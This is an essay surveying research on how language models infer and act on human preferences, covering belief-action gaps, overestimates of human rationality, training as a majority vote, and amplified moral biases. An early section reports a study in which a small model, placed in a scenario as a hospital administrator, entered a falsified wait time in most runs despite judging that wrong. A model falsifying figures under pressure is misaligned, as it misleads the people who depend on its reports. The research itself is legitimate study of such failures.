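In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small text maze with a key and a locked door. They trained simple classifiers to read the state of the maze from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the classifiers could tell with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, but it still often moved badly. In three closely examined cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. Editing the internal activity that carried this information had little effect on the next move, while swapping in the written reasoning from a different decision reliably changed it. Information can therefore be present, and even reportable, without controlling what the model does. To measure how far each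 move fell short of the model's own preferences, Okcu and colleagues inferred those preferences from its moves using the Boltzmann rule with $\beta$ set to 1. Their estimate of the gap therefore depends on an assumption about how rational the model is, just as it would for Ana.

Reasoning before acting narrowed the gap in the maze, but *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) found the reverse in conversation. The study compared four models' answers about which values they would encourage with the values present in the advice they then gave. Reasoning step by step first made the match worse in three of the four. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.45 to 0.42, where random answers would score about 0.30. The models often raised a value while reasoning and dropped it from the final advice, especially values to do with the person's own pleasure or achievement. The drop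 in score is small, and the scoring was done by another language model, which agreed only moderately well with human raters. But if the finding holds up, the reading on which Ana's evenings belong to her could be lost in the same way, since it rests on the sort of consideration that the models dropped.

The most careful test is *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which used 248 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a hospital administrator called Dana has to report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, and three jobs, including her own, depend on getting it below 30. When asked which option Dana should choose, OLMo-3, a small open model, consistently picked the honest figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, the model about one time in five took the action it had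 judged wrong, and it did so less often without the pressure. The comparison isn't quite even, because the model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. When it could reason about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgement.

That improvement has a drawback. Reasoning also made OLMo-3 more likely to follow a written rule in scenarios where doing so would harm an absent third party, and less likely to protect that person. A model may well have learned a great deal about when people think a rule should be set aside, and still follow the rule.

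Reblitz-Richardson also compared two models built on the same pretrained Llama weights, and so trained on the same text up to that point. Meta's version acted against its own judgement under pressure. The Allen Institute for AI made the other model, Tulu 3, using different post-training (the later stages, which shape a pretrained model with examples, ratings and written principles). The test detected no gap between Tulu 3's judgement and its actions. These are small models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. But because the two models share the same pretraining, the difference between them must come from their post-training.

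## Do language models read other people's choices as humans do?

If language models have absorbed the assumptions that people make about each other, they should interpret people's choices much as humans do. Simple choices are a good test, because psychologists have already measured how people make them and how onlookers interpret them. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on two tasks. In the first, the models predicted which of two gambles a person would take. In the second, they saw what a person had chosen and judged what that person liked. The best models predicted the gambles rather poorly but judged people's likes almost exactly as human onlookers do. Both results seem to have the same explanation, which is that the models assume people choose more rationally than they really do.

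### Predicting which gamble people take

The gambles came from choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 problems that researchers had put to real people, with at least 15 people answering each one. A problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems that stated the odds and gave people feedback. They compared the models' predictions with what people had chosen and with the choices of an imaginary person who always takes the option with the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability). In the example above, that person would take the 50% chance because its expected value is $6, but many real people would take the $5.

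When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected-value maximisation. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The published error figures make the gap easier to picture. They imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble in about 97% of the problems, while most people chose it in only about 74%. (This conversion assumes that Liu and colleagues scored each problem by the majority's choice, which fits their numbers.)

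More capable models mostly assumed that people were more rational. The correlation between the models' predictions of people's choices and expected value was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B, 0.80 for Llama-3-70B and 0.93 for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4o also gave much the same answers when it had to choose for itself as when it predicted what people would choose.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions matched neither people nor the imaginary maximiser very well. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 psychological theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's quick answers. The best fit was a mixture, in which GPT-4-Turbo usually treated people as roughly rational but sometimes ignored the odds completely. Reasoning stopped it from ignoring the odds, and did improve GPT-4o's predictions, raising their correlation with people's real choices from 0.48 to 0.61. Assuming that people are rational is a decent first guess, but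 the models overestimated how rational they are.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what a monkey would choose. Its answers followed expected value less closely than when the prompt described a man or woman of a given age (0.87 against about 0.97), and they matched the human data better (0.63 against at most 0.55). So GPT-4o could predict less rational choices, but it didn't predict them for people unless prompted to.

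The wording of the question probably exaggerated the effect. The question described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to work out the expected value.

Calling people irrational on this evidence also requires a normative assumption. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $12 may dislike risk, and most economists would treat that as a matter of taste. It is harder to defend the fact that the same people often avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is very unlikely, as buyers of lottery tickets do. But deciding which of these choices are mistakes is the problem the models are supposed to help with. The experiment shows that the models predicted people's choices wrongly, whether or not those choices were mistakes.

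### Inferring what someone likes

The other task came from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). Participants saw 47 choices that other people had made between bags of candy. The chosen bag always contained a candy called X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked X. They knew nothing about how the candies tasted, so they could judge only by what the chooser had taken and given up.

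In one of the 47 choices, a person takes a bag holding only candy X and leaves a bag holding A, B, C and D. In another, a person takes a bag holding X, A, B and C and leaves a bag holding only D. Participants ranked the first choice as showing the strongest liking for X of all 47 and ranked the second well down the list. Anyone who likes candy would take four pieces over one, so the second choice gives almost no evidence of liking X in particular.

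The Boltzmann rule, under which people usually but not always pick the better option, gives the same answer. Suppose the person either values every candy at 1 or values X at 4 and the rest at 1, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. A bag is worth the sum of its candies, and $\beta$ is 1. If all candies are worth 1, the probability of taking X alone is $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{4})$, or about 0.05. If X is worth 4, the two bags are worth the same and the probability is 0.5.

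| Choice | Probability if every candy is worth 1 | Probability if X is worth 4 | Chance that the person loves X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes X, leaves A, B, C and D | 0.05 | 0.50 | 91% |
| Takes X, A, B and C, leaves D | 0.95 | 0.998 | 51% |

Jern and colleagues used a version of this calculation that allowed for a range of values. Its ranking of the 47 choices correlated with the participants' ranking at 0.98.

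GPT-4 Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had every model compare them two at a time, for a total of 1,081 pairs. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's when it used step-by-step reasoning, but only 0.65 when it didn't. The models may have read about the original study, but the new format and the shuffled candies would have made a remembered answer hard to use.

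In another version, electric shocks replaced the candies. This changes what a choice means, because almost anyone would accept one shock to avoid four, so that choice doesn't show that the one shock is especially mild. People found this version harder and followed the rational calculation less closely. GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87, but its correlation with the calculation fell further, to 0.74 at best. So GPT-4o seems to have learned something of how people interpret choices, including some of the ways they depart from the rational calculation.

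### The same assumption in both tasks

People expect others to choose more sensibly than they really do. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who asked people to predict other people's choices between gambles. The predictions had the right general direction, but they were closer to expected value than the choices people made for themselves. A model that learned about people from what they write about each other could easily acquire the same expectation. It would then predict gambles badly, because real people choose less sensibly than that, but it would do well on the candy task, where it is scored against the judgments of people who share the expectation. A high score on that task means that GPT-4o agreed with onlookers, but nobody checked whether the person who gave up four candies really loved X.

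The match between models and people is less certain for the gambles. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices between the same gambles, so GPT-4o may overestimate how rationally people choose by more than people do. In another experiment, by Jern and colleagues, participants did not expect choosers to be perfect maximisers. The formula that fits their judgements allows for some mistakes, while a model that expects people to choose the higher-value gamble 97% of the time allows for very few.

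When someone makes an odd choice, an observer's conclusion depends heavily on how much room the observer leaves for mistakes. In *Social cognition*, a chapter of an online textbook, Jern describes Jules, who takes one peach when she could have had an apple, an orange and a banana. She may have made a mistake, or she may love peaches. The same two explanations apply to the person who took X over four other candies, and their probabilities depend on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.25$, which describes a careless chooser, the chance that this person loves X is only 61%. It rises to 91% with $\beta = 1$ and to more than 99% with $\beta = 2$. An observer who thinks people are more careful than they are will therefore take a slip as evidence of a strong preference.

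Suppose Ana pays $15 a month for a video service because she misread the page, and a $10 plan would have given her the same shows. A helper that expects her to choose carefully will conclude that she values something about the more expensive plan, and will renew it. When she stays up late, the same helper will be more likely to conclude that she endorses staying up. Researchers already had this problem when they wrote in by hand the assumption that people are nearly rational. A model could bring the problem back by learning that assumption from human text, because an assumption that comes from people can still be wrong about Ana.

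People set the assumption aside when they have a reason to, as they did in Evans and colleagues' donut experiments once they knew an agent's history. Human text presumably contains such exceptions too. But the experiments with gambles, candies and shocks did not require the models to recognize them. The choices were abstract, the choosers had no plans to break and no regrets afterwards, and no chooser made conflicting decisions. These experiments show that the models of 2024 made the same general assumption about choices as people do, but not whether they could tell when it fails.

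### Reasoning models and conversational models

Most of the newer studies measure what models choose for themselves, which may differ from what they predict people will choose. A good poker player, for example, expects beginners to play badly. In GPT-4o, though, the model's own choices and its predictions about people were linked, so the newer results are still useful for this question.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave risky choices to 20 models and 360 people. The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to show where people depart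 from maximising expected value. Neither group of models chose much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest to people, with a correlation of 0.42.

Ge and colleagues traced the split mainly to training for mathematical reasoning. For example, the ordinary version of one small Qwen model was in the conversational group, while its mathematical version was in the reasoning group. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models that think before answering are more rational across several model families and maximise expected gains unless told to do otherwise.

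*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares five models with 120 people in a betting game. A coin lies under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on the colour. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, people staked about a quarter of their money, and more as the odds improved. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, staked about 90% whatever the odds. They earned the highest scores, but an observer who expected people to bet like that would misread almost every cautious player.

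How a gamble is presented also matters. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of past payouts, all the leading models became more like people, and the conversational models changed most. Models therefore tend to calculate most when they are given the odds, and everyday choices rarely come with stated odds.

### Whether newer models still overestimate people

A guessing game tests this more directly, because winning depends on predicting the other players. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If all the players were perfectly rational and knew that the others were too, they would all pick 0. Real players pick higher numbers, so someone who picks 0 usually loses. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that economists tried the game on models that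 included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says the models often lost by playing "too smart", whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. In this game, newer models also overestimated how rational people are, as GPT-4o did with gambles.

The same problem may affect predictions about computer security. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that larger and newer models were not consistently better at simulating ordinary users. GPT-4.1-Nano did better than the full GPT-4.1, and extended reasoning gave GPT-5 no advantage. The study attributes this to capable models producing idealised answers, while real users treat security as a distraction from whatever they are trying to do. That seems right, but poor simulation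 could have other causes.

The largest comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), covers far more than gambles. It uses transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how well models predict each response. Models with only pretraining predicted responses better than post-trained versions of the same models. The gap was small on average (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models), but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Qwen models. The gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks, where human shortcuts and biases matter most.

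Liu and colleagues suspected that models assume people are rational because editors remove mistakes from books and articles before anyone trains on them. If that were the only cause, a model should idealise people as much right after pretraining as it does after post-training. Binz and colleagues' results suggest that post-training adds a good deal to the effect, although they measured how well models predict people in general, not how rational the models assume people to be. They also found that giving a model a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores hardly improved its predictions of that participant, so a model that predicts people well on average may still miss what is particular to one person.

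Training can also have the opposite effect. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained on earlier human experiments, predicted people better even on tasks it hadn't seen. But *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that Centaur performed near chance in a game about gathering and using clues, and was no better than comparable Llama models. Another study, *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), rewarded a small Qwen model for predicting the choices in choices13k. After training, its reasoning mentioned expected value 6,495 times, risk aversion 5,210 times and loss aversion (disliking a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain) 1,676 times. When rewarded for predicting people's choices, even a small model can use the ideas that explain why people depart from maximizing expected value.

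### Choices without stated odds

The newest models don't look especially rational in choices that don't involve gambles. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts described the purchase as a treat, and others described it as ordinary and practical. Across these and similar cues, the average model was more than twice as likely to buy the better product when the cue suggested pleasure. People respond in the same direction. Having four Qwen models reason first didn't reliably shrink the effect, and sometimes increased it.

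The resemblance may be superficial. Sun and colleagues were testing a theory that a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. The models reached human-looking choices in some other way, so a helper that assumed Ana's mind worked like its own could predict her purchase correctly and still be wrong about her reasons.

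Language models do better at recognising which reasons are plausible. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student wanted small classes, and it doesn't occur to us that they wanted a name early in the alphabet. A standard statistical method doesn't favour either explanation. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked a language model why someone might choose each option in a set of choices, and used those reasons to guide the statistical method. In experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, with about 450 people each, this predicted people's later choices better than using random features as the guide.

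This is good evidence for the part of Armstrong's argument about relevance, since the model supplied a human sense of what could matter to someone making a choice. Participants could also correct the system's explanations of their choices, which could improve the predictions further. But the method still treats each choice as an expression of preference. If someone picked a film by mistake and deleted the explanation, the choice would still count towards the estimate of what they like.

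## Does learning from many writers cancel one person's mistakes?

One person's mistake may matter little to a model trained on the writing of millions. If one advice columnist misjudges letters like Ana's, plenty of others will get them right, and their replies can outweigh the bad ones. This effect is called the wisdom of crowds, and language models can produce it even if nobody designed them to. It removes mistakes that differ from writer to writer but strengthens those that most writers share.

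### How training becomes a vote

Suppose 100 columnists answer the same letter about staying up late. Sixty say to lock the phone away, and 40 say to enjoy the evening. A model that learns to predict their replies does best by giving the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. In general, if writer $i$ gives the reply $y$ to the text $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$, and all $k$ writers contribute equally, an ideal model learns the average:

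$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask when such a model can do better than the best of the people it learned from. They prove that it can't if it draws its replies at random from the average, because its expected score is then the average of the writers' scores, which is never higher than the best one.

The model can do better if it favours the likelier replies. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it does so. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Ana gets the advice to lock the phone away 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5, and about 98% of the time at 0.1. Near zero, the model always gives the most common reply, as a majority vote among the columnists would.

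Voting can be very powerful. If 101 writers are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that most of them are right is

$$\sum_{j=51}^{101} \binom{101}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\; 0.4^{\,101-j} \approx 0.98$$

If the writers share a bias that makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the same sum, with 0.4 and 0.6 exchanged, gives the majority vote about a 2% chance of being right. The vote is then much less reliable than a single writer.

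A language model predicts the next word, and the most likely word doesn't always reflect the most common opinion among the writers it learned from. Suppose 55 writers think Ana is giving in to temptation, and 45 think she is fine as she is. If 30 of the first group begin their answers with "She" and 25 with "Ana", while everyone in the second group begins with "Nothing", the most likely first word is "Nothing", which comes from the minority. Asking the model for a one-letter answer avoids this problem, but people rarely ask for one in conversation.

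### Chess players and invented facts

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small models on games from the website Lichess between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the rules or the board positions. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, mostly through large gains in a small number of positions. We would expect this if weak players usually play reasonably but blunder at critical moments, each in a different way. Their blunders would be spread over many moves, so the sensible move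 would still be the most common.

The third model didn't surpass the 1500-rated players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one in more than random blunders. In common positions, moves also varied less in the games that included stronger players. If this explanation is right, many of the mistakes that remain at 1500 are shared by players of that level, so a vote can't remove them. The models were also small and played without seeing the board, which may have contributed to the result.

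When there are many possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most writers are wrong. Suppose one writer in ten knows the answer to a question with ten options, and the other nine guess at random. Because the guesses are spread evenly over all ten options, the right answer gets $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ of the probability, and each wrong answer gets only 0.09.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found this effect in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They invented many facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and was wrong about the rest. They then trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed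 close to that of a single expert.

The experts in that test made independent mistakes. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it. A model can still learn the right answers if the people who know a subject write about it more than others do. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they prove that the model can outperform both only if

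$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is the quality of expert $a$'s answer to question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the writing on that question that comes from $a$. The condition requires that, on balance, experts who give better answers to a question also write more about it. In another experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but a model that learned from enough experts became almost perfectly accurate when the experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

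This condition probably holds for law or cryptography, where specialists do much of the writing. It is less likely to hold for Ana's evenings. Sleep specialists write a lot about late nights, but Ana knows more than they do about what she gets from hers.

### When writers share a mistake

Most groups of writers fall somewhere between complete independence and a single shared bias. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a theorem for this case. Let $S$ stand for whatever the voters have in common on a given question, such as their education or the wording they are responding to, and let $p(S)$ be each voter's chance of being right in that situation. As the number of voters grows,

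$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \to P\big(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Suppose each writer is right 60% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 40% of the time on the fifth, where they share a prejudice. With 101 writers, the majority is right on about 79% of all questions. Adding more writers can't raise this above 80%, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on the fifth question.

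The theorem also implies that a group of correlated voters is equivalent to a much smaller group of independent ones. If the correlation between voters is $\gamma$, the vote share of $n$ voters is about as stable as that of $n/(1 + (n-1)\gamma)$ independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, the 101 writers are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Nine independent writers who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent writers.

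Taking the most common answer from several language models doesn't solve the problem if the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

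*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that averaging across a group of people also often gives only a modest advantage over choosing one member at random, and that a few striking successes may partly explain the reputation of the "wisdom of crowds."

If most writers assume that other people choose rationally, a majority vote among them would not correct that assumption either. GPT-4o seemed to share the assumption with human onlookers.

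### Choosing between whole lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can find what most people prefer when individual answers are noisy. They showed people pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. In one sample story, Mia grows up playing folk music with her father and brothers, tours with the family band, collects cowboy boots, never marries, and dies of meningitis. The study used 28 basic stories and randomly varied details such as income, age at death and whether the story mentioned hardship at work.

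The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4, instructed to answer as an adult American, judged the same pairs twice, once by giving a single letter immediately and once after reasoning.

| Measure | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
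| Correlation with own choice when asked again | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| Estimated chance of inferring the majority preference | n/a | 86% | 92% |

Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, which gives the correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. That could happen simply because people's answers contain careless mistakes and GPT-5.4's don't, so Abdel Haq and colleagues used a statistical model to separate three things.

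They first estimated how noisy people's choices were. Some people saw one pair again about four weeks later, and they made the same choice 74% of the time. In their statistical model, each person has a fixed preference for every pair but answers at random with probability $\nu$. The correlation between the two answers is $(1-\nu)^2$. Setting this equal to 0.49 gives $\nu = 0.30$, so people behaved as if they answered at random 30% of the time.

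Abdel Haq and colleagues next measured how much people's preferences really differ. If everyone had the same preferences, two people would agree with each other as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answers. The correlation between people was only 0.22, compared with 0.49 for one person's repeated answers, and the gap measures how much preferences differ. After removing the noise, they estimate that an average pair of options divides people 80 to 20.

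These two estimates limit how well anything could predict a random person's choice from the majority preference alone. If GPT-5.4's underlying choice always matched that preference, its immediate answers would have a correlation of 0.38 with people's choices, after allowing for its own noise. The actual correlation was 0.33, and the 86% is the ratio of the actual correlation to that limit. The same ratio is 92% for its answers after reasoning. The statistical model treats the remaining pairs as coin flips, some of which match the majority by chance, so GPT-5.4's underlying choice would match the majority in about 93% to 96% of pairs.

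Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the data are compatible with GPT-5.4 inferring the majority preference anywhere from about two thirds of the time to always.

The study also valued each story in terms of income. A value of 0.5 means that a story's relationships, work and hobbies added as much to its appeal, relative to the average story, as about 65% more income would. The values from GPT-5.4's immediate answers closely tracked people's ($R^2$ of 0.84) and were on the same scale (slope of 1.00). When the model reasoned first, its values matched people's less closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.58 and a slope of 1.28.

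The values of single attributes matched less well. In its immediate answers, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life 44% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work 32% less, although both gaps could be due to chance. After reasoning, it valued a longer life 126% more than people did, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Reasoning improved predictions of people's choices but not estimates of how they trade one good thing against another. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that such trade-offs may depend more on feeling than on deliberation.

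GPT-5.4 probably hadn't memorized the answers. A research assistant had written the stories by November 2022, and the researchers collected the model's choices before they published the survey or its results. The model's training data may have included earlier research on how people value money and years of life, but that research contained no values for these 28 stories.

The results are consistent with a model that learned many people's preferences and removed much of the individual noise, but they don't show that a vote among writers produced the match. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested only post-trained models, because models with only pretraining may not answer such questions consistently. Post-training may therefore account for part of the agreement.

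The choices were also hypothetical, and all the participants lived in the United States. The study didn't recover any particular person's preferences either. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, risk, long life and similar matters. Neither addition clearly improved its predictions. Binz and colleagues found much the same with psychology experiments.

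A majority preference may contain a shared mistake. Suppose most people overestimate how much a higher income would improve their lives. They would choose the richer life too often, and a model that made the same choices would score well. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether GPT-5.4 recovered preferences or "biases that masquerade as preferences". They argue that what people write about their lives may sometimes be a better guide than what they do, because temptation and inattention distort behaviour. That would help with Ana if people who write about late nights are calmer than people who are having them.

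### Biases in moral advice

If most people slightly prefer one answer, a vote can make that preference look strong. Several studies have found that models show some human biases more strongly than people do. According to *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o and other models were more biased than people in judging competence from faces. A forced choice between two options could exaggerate a small preference, but the models were still more biased than people when they gave ratings on a nine-point scale.

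*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind and concerns moral advice. It compared four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the conversational version of Llama 3.1) with 285 people from a representative American sample. The study used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine problems that set a person's own interest against the good of a group, such as saving water in a drought. Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, tested whether the answers changed with the wording and whether the results held for everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum.

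People often judge harm they cause by acting more severely than harm they allow by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate that helps many people. Participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

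The models also tended to answer "no" however a question was phrased. In the dilemmas from Reddit, reversing the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while the four models' bias towards "no" ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Such a model might answer "no" both when Ana asks whether she should start locking her phone at eleven and when she asks whether she should leave it unlocked.

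A vote among writers doesn't explain these results well. If the writers resembled the participants, who divided about evenly over the altruistic option, we wouldn't expect a vote to favour it 99% of the time. A vote also wouldn't create a strong preference for "no" that people barely have.

In their fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The conversational version showed both biases strongly. The version with only pretraining and Centaur, the version trained on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. So the biases probably came from the later training that turned the model into a chatbot, and the study isn't direct evidence that averaging over many writers amplifies their errors.

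Pretraining still seems to matter for other biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on the data normally used for the other, and measured 32 biases, including anchoring. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data, and the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. But the groups were only loosely separated. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.03.

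These findings can be reconciled with those of Cheung and colleagues. Itzhak and colleagues compare OLMo and T5 before and after tuning on three biases. Both models scored close to zero before tuning. After tuning, the scores were larger and sometimes went in opposite directions, and swapping the tuning data mostly left those directions unchanged. Pretraining may therefore influence which way a bias goes, while later training brings it out. Pretrained models may also answer these questions too erratically for a bias to show.

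Tests of moral judgement are also sensitive to small changes in presentation. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. In the study of life stories, the order of the two stories affected GPT-5.4's immediate choices about five times as much as people's, and in the opposite direction.

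Calling omission bias an error also requires a normative assumption. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On their view, a model that favours inaction has learned something about morality, even if it takes the idea too far. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that deciding which biases a model should keep is itself an ethical choice. A vote can show that most people share a tendency, but not whether that tendency is a mistake or a value.

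### Voting within one person

When people disagree with each other, it is at least clear who the voters are. If 80 people out of 100 prefer a longer life and 20 prefer a richer one, a majority vote gives an answer, although it overrides the 20. With three or more options, there may be no overall winner, because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

It is much less clear what should count as a vote when Ana disagrees with herself. If each night is a vote, videos win nine to one, but if each morning's promise is a vote, sleep wins every time. Sleep also wins if every waking hour gets a vote, because she wants an early night for most of the day and videos for only two hours. Videos win again if only her free hours count, on the grounds that she isn't tired from work or worrying about tomorrow then. Each tally could be accurate, so choosing among them requires a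 normative assumption about which of Ana's moods should count.

Averaging over Ana's nights would help only if the late ones were random slips. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained on even a single expert's behaviour can outperform that expert, provided the expert usually chooses well and the mistakes are random. If Ana is giving in to temptation, she repeats the same mistake from night to night, just as a group of writers can all make the same mistake.

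Averaging also cannot show whether an inconsistency is a mistake. When people saw the same pair of life stories a second time, they chose the other life about a quarter of the time. Some may have read carelessly, some may have changed their minds during the four weeks, and others may have been torn between the two lives both times. The statistical model gives each person one fixed preference for each pair, so it counts all of these reversals as noise.

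## Can a model tell temptation from what a person endorses?

When Ana pays $15 a month because she misread the page, anyone can show her the $10 plan, and she will agree that she made a mistake. It is harder to tell whether her late nights are mistakes. At eleven she thinks staying up is worth it and at breakfast she thinks it wasn't, but she may have had all the facts right both times.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, draw the same distinction. Some energy suppliers sell an identical product at different tariffs. Ranking those tariffs by price doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, so by that ranking a household that pays more than it needs to has made a mistake. They contrast this with an experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were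 hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than those who chose just after lunch. The hour of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but we can't tell from that whether an apple or a Mars bar was the right choice, and comparing prices wouldn't settle it either.

### The same person a day apart

Economists usually describe temptation with a simpler relative of the hyperbolic discounting that Evans and colleagues built into their planner. Everything later than the present loses the same fraction of its value:

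$$U_t = u_t + b\,(u_{t+1} + u_{t+2} + \dots)$$

Here $u_t$ is how good the present period is, and $b$ is the bias factor, a number between 0 and 1. Economists write it as β, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter. Suppose $b = 0.5$, a video tonight is worth 6 to Ana, and being alert tomorrow is worth 10. At eleven she compares 6 with $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, so she watches the video. The day before, both are in the future, so she compares $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ with 5 and plans an early night. The plan favours sleep whatever $b$ is, because $b$ reduces both values by the same proportion. She breaks the plan whenever $b$ is below 0.6.

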